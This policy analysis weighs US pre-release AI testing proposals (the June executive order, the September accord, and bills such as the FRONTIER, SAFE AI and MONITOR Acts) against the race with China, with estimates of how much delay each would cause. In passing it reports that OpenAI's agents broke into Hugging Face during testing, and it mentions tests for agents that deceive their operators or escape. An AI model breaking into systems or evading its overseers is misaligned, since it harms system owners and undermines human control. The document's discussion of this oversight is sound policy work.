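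The delays accumulate if each new model has to wait until its predecessor finishes review. A company that develops three generations a year would lose 90 days if each review took 30, so 12 months of work would take about 15. After seven generations, it would be seven months behind its original schedule, which equals Epoch's average gap. The internal gap would shrink too, because the company would be developing models more slowly as well as releasing them later.

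Few proposals would make a company stop all work on its next model during a release delay. A more likely problem is a rule that keeps the company's own staff from using the delayed model, as the SAFE AI Act and the leaked terms of the federal framework might. Suppose that using the delayed model would let engineers work 20% faster. In 30 days without it, they would do the work that takes 25 days with it, so the next model would be finished five days later.

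| Rule during a 30-day review | First model late by | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff keep working and use the new model | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Staff keep working but can't use the new model | 30 days | 35 days | 40 days |
| Work on the next model has to wait | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

With a 20% speedup, the ban on in-house use sets developers back about 15 days a year. If the model doubled the engineers' speed, the loss would be 45 days a year, or 15 per review. So the more AI contributes to AI research, the more it matters whether a testing rule covers internal use. A rule that looks harmless in 2026 could cause long delays later, even if its wording stays the same.

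Supporters of banning internal use of a model during its safety review can argue that a model can misbehave inside the company before any customer sees it, as OpenAI's incidents showed. But supporters who also want to protect the American lead should prefer safeguards that let engineers keep using the model, such as monitoring and restricted access.

### Revenue and customers

A release delay could also slow development by reducing the money available for it. When a company launches every model a month late, it earns each month roughly what it would otherwise have earned the month before. If its sales grow by 5% a month and all the growth comes from new models, the delay makes them about 5% lower at any given time.

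If the company also bought 5% less computing power, its lead would shrink by about a week, or by about 15 days if it bought 10% less, according to the formula based on IFP's estimate. These figures are probably too high for a short delay, since existing customers keep paying for the previous model and investors supply part of the money for chips. By comparison, Anthropic may be giving up 5–7% of its revenue because of its defenses against distillation, according to Hindustan Times, and still thinks the defenses are worthwhile.

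The loss would be larger if customers left for good. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much to run as Claude Fable 5, and Z.ai announced it the day after the government's order made Anthropic withdraw Fable. A business already worried about its AI bill would have had two reasons to consider the Chinese model. It would be comparing released models, so the public gap matters here. If that gap were four months instead of seven, more customers might decide that the cheaper model is good enough.

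Chinese models are already popular by some measures. Seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese, according to Mozilla. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese ones.

Usage is a poor guide to revenue, though, because cheap models can process a lot of text without earning much. From May to September 2025, providers of closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter. That figure predates Mozilla's count, so the share may have fallen since. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

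The six Chinese developers' combined revenue is small enough that it would rise by about 10% if 1% of the two American companies' sales moved to them. But a customer that downloads an open-weight model may pay the Chinese developer nothing. If the customer ran the model on rented American chips, an American cloud company would get the money.

Switching to a Chinese model can also be difficult. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, so most businesses would have to use it through a hosting company. Chinese developers may not have the capacity to serve many new customers themselves. When DeepSeek released its cheap V4 model, the Council on Foreign Relations considered the price irrelevant for the time being because the company was short of computing power.

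According to ChinaTalk, slowing down would probably hurt American developers, but the revenue they lose might not go to Chinese companies. If a review holds up OpenAI's new model, a dissatisfied customer can turn to Anthropic or Google. OpenAI loses the sale, but the money still pays for American chips and research. Amazon also says it won't have enough computing power to meet cloud demand in 2026 or 2027, so other American customers could use some of the capacity freed by a delayed launch.

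This reply is strongest when reviews delay one company at a time. If a rule delayed every American developer's next model by three months, customers would have to choose between existing American models and whatever Chinese companies had released in the meantime. Many would probably still stay with their American model, because moving a business to a new one takes work and three months is not a long wait. A company that was already testing a Chinese model to save money would be the most likely to leave.

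## How Washington has weighed testing against the race with China

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government about the training and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration shifted its focus to winning the AI race, particularly against China, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

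### The cancelled signing

Anthropic's Mythos model, with its unprecedented hacking ability, put testing back on the agenda in the spring of 2026. Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would have let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The government had briefed the leading companies on the draft, and at least two, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they supported it.

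The administration was divided. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its leading role in testing through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted that role. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

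Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters it was called off because the order might shrink the American lead over China, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) gives the same reason.

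David Sacks had phoned the president that morning. Kahn reports that Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier in the week and had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. Press accounts describe similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, although Musk denied making one. Both men run companies that build frontier models, so they had commercial reasons to want a lighter process, whatever its effect on the race with China.

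China may not have been the only reason. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation". His own supporters were also pressing him to do more. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had just urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with existential risks from AI, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

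### What changed by June

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The Associated Press's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) said that day that it wasn't clear how much the two versions differed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compared the signed order with the May draft and found two notable changes, both in the section on frontier models.

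| | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who decides which models are covered | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST |
| Licensing | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |

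Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

Sacks had complained that the review would slow American releases and that a voluntary system could turn into a licensing regime. The revision addresses only the first complaint. The disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" was already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, so it can't be what changed his mind.

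The two complaints are linked. Under a voluntary order, a company that found 90 days too long could have offered 20 days or none at all, so the May draft could have taken away much of the United States' lead only if companies felt unable to refuse. Anyone who expected that would care a lot about the length written into the order, because officials would come to expect companies to wait that long. Cutting it to 30 days limits the damage even if the order later becomes mandatory.

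The change could therefore mean that Trump took the argument about losing the lead seriously and decided that 30 days was a small enough part of it to give up. It could also be an ordinary compromise between the draft's 90 days and the 14 that some companies wanted. Neither Trump's remark nor the order includes an estimate of how much of the lead a day of review would use up.

The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does. But a developer can ask whether a model still under development will be covered, so some of the process can start early.

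The order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. It also doesn't require a developer to wait for the results of the government's tests or to fix any problems they reveal.

### The August framework and the September accord

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. The White House finalized it by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House kept the terms secret, and the leaked terms may not match the final text.

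The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the administration solved the problem it identified in May. If the administration shortened the window because of the lead over China, the rules on when the window starts and what staff may do in the meantime matter about as much as its length. A developer that was not at the August meeting would have had trouble planning for the window.

Trump then signed a White House accord on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP describes it as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it did not rule out later regulation. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts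 work with a 120-day clock*).

Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the White House's account of what the companies agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They are also to announce a process for controls that check whether models are getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
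- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Hashim and colleagues describe the first date as a deadline set by the task force. The White House's wording is softer, and the accord remains voluntary, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that missed the date. None of the milestones requires a company to wait before releasing a model, so it could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a model the auditor hadn't examined on 1 January.

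The accord could still delay a release if an auditor found something alarming and the company decided to fix it first. Its main advantage over the state laws is that it should bring in auditors sooner. Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028, while the companies agreed to hire their auditors within four weeks of the December meeting. That leaves very little time to choose an auditor and agree on what it may see, and the milestones deal more with hiring than with the quality of the audit.

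### What the government actually requires

Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. This would be wrong as a statement about the law, because the June order disclaims licensing. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the government gets an "early look" and that the order creates no preclearance regime. MeriTalk still described the arrangement as voluntary in mid-November. Later that month, a summary of Tam's *United States*, a post for the law firm Baker McKenzie, said that the administration had largely favored voluntary safeguards and that none of the mandatory proposals in Congress had become law.

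The claim has more support as a description of what has happened to particular models. In the spring, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports that Kahn cites. In June, the government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. In each case, the company had to wait for officials to agree before it could widen access.

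But these were decisions about individual models, and the US government didn't treat similar models alike. Kahn calls the restrictions on Mythos "ad hoc" licensing for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, yet the US government didn't apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to it. These episodes all came before the August framework. Google tested Gemini 4 Argon with agencies before the model's wider release in October, but that doesn't mean it needed their permission.

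As of December 2026, a developer can legally release a frontier model in the United States without federal approval. If the model is exceptionally good at hacking, the developer should expect officials to take an interest but can't be sure how far they will go. That uncertainty is a drawback of the present system, and a clear statute could remove it, even one that was stricter on paper.

### The bills in Congress

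Several bills would make testing mandatory. The table below lists the main ones, with a dash for any term that the published summaries and reporting do not specify.

| Proposal | Length of review | Who tests | Power to block | In-house use | If the review is late | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, possibly 30 more | NSA | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | — | Developer may release | — |
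| Anthropic's draft | Periodic, no fixed wait reported | Developers and independent evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A court could apparently halt it | No required wait reported | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act | No waiting period reported | Developers, with outside audits | Emergency authority | Developers report risks | Release doesn't wait for an audit | July version overrides some; November revision only weaker ones |
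| SAFE AI Act (draft) | — | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Tests required first | — | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | — | Independent organizations | No release without approval | — | Presumably the developer waits | Keeps stronger ones |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Under the bill, the NSA would receive a model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before its first release and after substantial modifications. The reviews would cover whether a model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, so the bill would cover more subjects than the June order and carry more legal force.

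The FRONTIER Act is much closer to the state laws. The July version requires developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers must also tell the government about catastrophic risks from their models, including from in-house use, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill text, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk by the same casualty and dollar figures as California's law.

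Anthropic's draft instead uses the same figures in its standard for stopping a model. CNA reports that the danger must also be imminent and involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These requirements would make a halt rare. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Two of the strictest proposals, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, are recent. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released a discussion draft by early December. The MONITOR Act appeared at about the same time. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills, in part because its limits could in effect let CAISI ban fully automated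 AI research.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. A developer that releases three generations of models a year would release four or five in that time. The delay would give the government a chance to hire testers, which someone worried about the race might find useful, but someone worried about self-improving AI might think the danger would arrive before the other measures took effect.

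#### Proposals with other triggers

Some proposals could affect when developers can release or run their systems without requiring a review before each release. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make covered companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would not delay a release by a developer that already has such controls.

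Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that break-in. The bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter system that goes further than any of the bills in the table. It would require federal approval for high-risk AI systems and separate congressional approval for any AI company worth at least $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is a framework and has not been introduced as a bill. Requiring an act of Congress seems much more likely to disrupt a company's schedule than any 30-day review.

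Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build an even more advanced one. Going without the model for 90 days would set a developer back 15 days if the model made engineers 20% faster, and 45 days if it doubled their speed. A company with three model generations a year would lose between 45 and 135 days of development a year.

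Amodei presumably accepts this, because the proposal is meant to slow self-improvement. Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

#### What supporters and opponents say about China

Supporters of the bills mostly deny that testing conflicts with the race. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that call for federal safety standards and continuous testing. She said that America can lead by building systems that are "not only more capable, but safer and more secure", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, also begins with the idea that "America must lead the world in artificial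 intelligence".

Safer products could help American companies win customers, as Cantwell's statement implies. But that possibility doesn't address the narrower objection that a review will delay a model's release. A 60-day review could improve a model but leave the American public with an older one for two months.

The main opponents have used the China argument more often against testing in general than against the details of a bill. Sacks warned about an FDA for AI, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow the technology down as coming from "negative forces". Senator Cruz has been more specific. He blocked a bill that would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days' access to models, but by October he was saying he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. That position could accommodate something like the FRONTIER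 Act or Anthropic's draft, neither of which makes a company wait for a government agency to finish testing.

### Design choices that limit delay

Under the American AI Security Act, a 30-day review would delay a developer with 21 days of other launch work by 9 days, or by 39 days if the NSA used its extension. If Chinese developers were delayed half as long, the public gap would shrink by at most about 20 days, which is noticeable but small beside a seven-month lead. A statute could shorten the delay by letting the review begin before the model is finished.

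The deadline doesn't cap the total delay, however. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, and that work could continue after the review ends. If the agency used all 60 days and then asked for a repair that took another 20, the same developer would be 59 days late. A separate deadline for checking repairs would help, as would a rule that the agency can demand only changes related to the dangers it is supposed to test for.

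#### What happens on the last day

The bill's default release keeps companies from waiting in a queue, but it gives an overworked agency a reason to issue hasty recommendations just before the deadline so that the model isn't released without any review. The developer would then have to deal with poorly considered demands.

A licensing system has the opposite problem, because an official who approves a dangerous model may lose his job, while few people will notice if he takes another month over a safe one. Unless the MONITOR Act sets a firm deadline and specifies what happens when it passes, a shortage of testers would make American developers wait while their Chinese competitors released new models. This version of the lost-lead argument is the hardest to answer by citing the length of a review, because the law wouldn't determine that length.

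A middle course is to allow release by default but let the government ask a court for more time when it has found a serious problem. Anthropic's draft comes close to this. But a judge would need time to rule on a technical dispute, and if the government had to show imminent mass harm, it might lose even when another month of testing was sensible. Congress could set a lower standard for a short extension than for an indefinite ban.

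#### Which models and companies are covered

A high threshold keeps small companies out of the process and shortens the queue for everyone else. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act requires anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations to publish reports. It requires a yearly outside audit only for developers that have $50 million in revenue and have spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months.

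These thresholds help competition within the United States more than they help the American lead over China. The best models usually come from companies well above the thresholds, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Exempting a startup that spends $900 million speeds the release of the next leading model only by giving reviewers more time to work on it.

A threshold based on capability would target the danger more precisely. Under the June order, a leading developer can release a model without a review if the model's hacking abilities are below the government's benchmark. But someone has to test the model to determine that, and the benchmark is classified, so a company may have trouble predicting whether its model will need a review. Size and spending are cruder measures, but a company can check them itself.

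#### Who pays for the testers

Most proposals that avoid a government queue do so by using outside evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay these evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The supply of testers could then grow with the number of models, without Congress having to increase CAISI's budget first. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again might be lenient, even if each fee is fixed in advance.

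Gottheimer objects that outside organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about tests that involve classified information. A Democratic aide working on Cantwell's principles suggested that national security experts test whether models can help with weapons, while outside organizations could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The two groups could work at the same time, so this division might save some days and spare scarce government staff.

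Another option is to charge companies for government reviews. At 24 reviews a year, a fee of $1 million each would more than triple CAISI's budget. The fee would add 0.004% to the cost of a model that took $25 billion to train, and a day of delay probably costs a large developer more than the fee would.

### Fees and deadlines at the drug regulator

The United States has tried fees and deadlines before, at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which critics cite as a warning. In 1992, after years of complaints about slow drug reviews, Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted the goal of eventually acting on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of the most important ones within six. A later renewal of the law cut the goal for standard applications to ten months.

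The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. If AI reviews could be shortened by a similar proportion, a 30-day review would take about 16 days and fit within the 21 days of launch work in the earlier example.

The FDA sped up its reviews without letting drugs go on sale automatically when it misses its review goal. The agency can meet that goal by rejecting an application and asking for more evidence. This is encouraging for people who want strict review, because it suggests that a regulator can work faster while keeping the power to reject applications.

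The fees and the goals began at the same time, so the overall trend can't show how much each contributed. It doesn't support giving CAISI a 30-day deadline with its existing staff. The FDA also had years to hire and train people. An AI testing agency that received $100 million tomorrow would still have to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for experts, and new employees would need months to get clearances.

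Faster reviews may also have let more unsafe drugs through. The same 2002 report found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, about 5% of new drugs approved from 1993 to 2000, compared with about 3% of those approved in the eight years before. It cautioned that the size of the difference depended on the years compared, and with so few withdrawals, a handful of drugs could change the result. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines had more safety problems afterward than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data. If the effect is real, rushing to meet deadlines could explain it, and a 30-day deadline leaves reviewers far less slack than a ten-month one.

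The comparison has other limits:

- A drug reviewer mostly examines the results of trials that the company has already completed. An AI tester has to run many of the tests, and for agents there are still no standard ones.
- A drug stays the same for decades. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after the limited launch of GPT-5.6, so even a 14-month review would be useless for a frontier model.
- Foreign companies need the FDA's approval to sell drugs in the United States. A Chinese developer can publish the weights of a model for Americans to download, so an AI review would not bind both sides equally.

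The size of the fees is probably the most useful part of the precedent. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. At that price, 24 frontier model reviews a year would bring in over $96 million, nearly ten times CAISI's allocation. Drug companies have repeatedly supported renewing the fees, presumably because they value a predictable answer more than the money. AI companies that complain about slow reviewers might support fees for the same reason.

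### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Data centers are also a local grievance, so the poll is only weak evidence that voters support testing models.

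These majorities are large, but Democrats would still need Republican support to make law. A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republicans there. To override a veto, with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Trump's view of the race with China therefore still matters, and he is much more likely to sign a bill with a short window or none.

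There are signs of Republican interest. Lawler sponsored the American AI Security Act, Celeste Maloy sponsored the SAFE AI Act, and Moran co-chairs a new House caucus that wants to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. The FRONTIER Act may be losing Republican support. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan but has not formally joined her November revision.

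Lawmakers could find it harder to agree on state law than on testing. Industry wants one national rule, but Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on the role of state law or on which core ideas should go into a final bill.

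Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Pre-release testing isn't on the list as AP describes it, so Democrats who want a testing rule would have to add one.

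Congress is unlikely to pass much before January. Lieu wants the outgoing Congress to adopt his shutdown bill, but Crowell & Moring thinks it is more likely to act on AI chip exports. Bills that don't pass will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The New York and Illinois safety laws take effect on 1 January, a few days before the new Congress meets.
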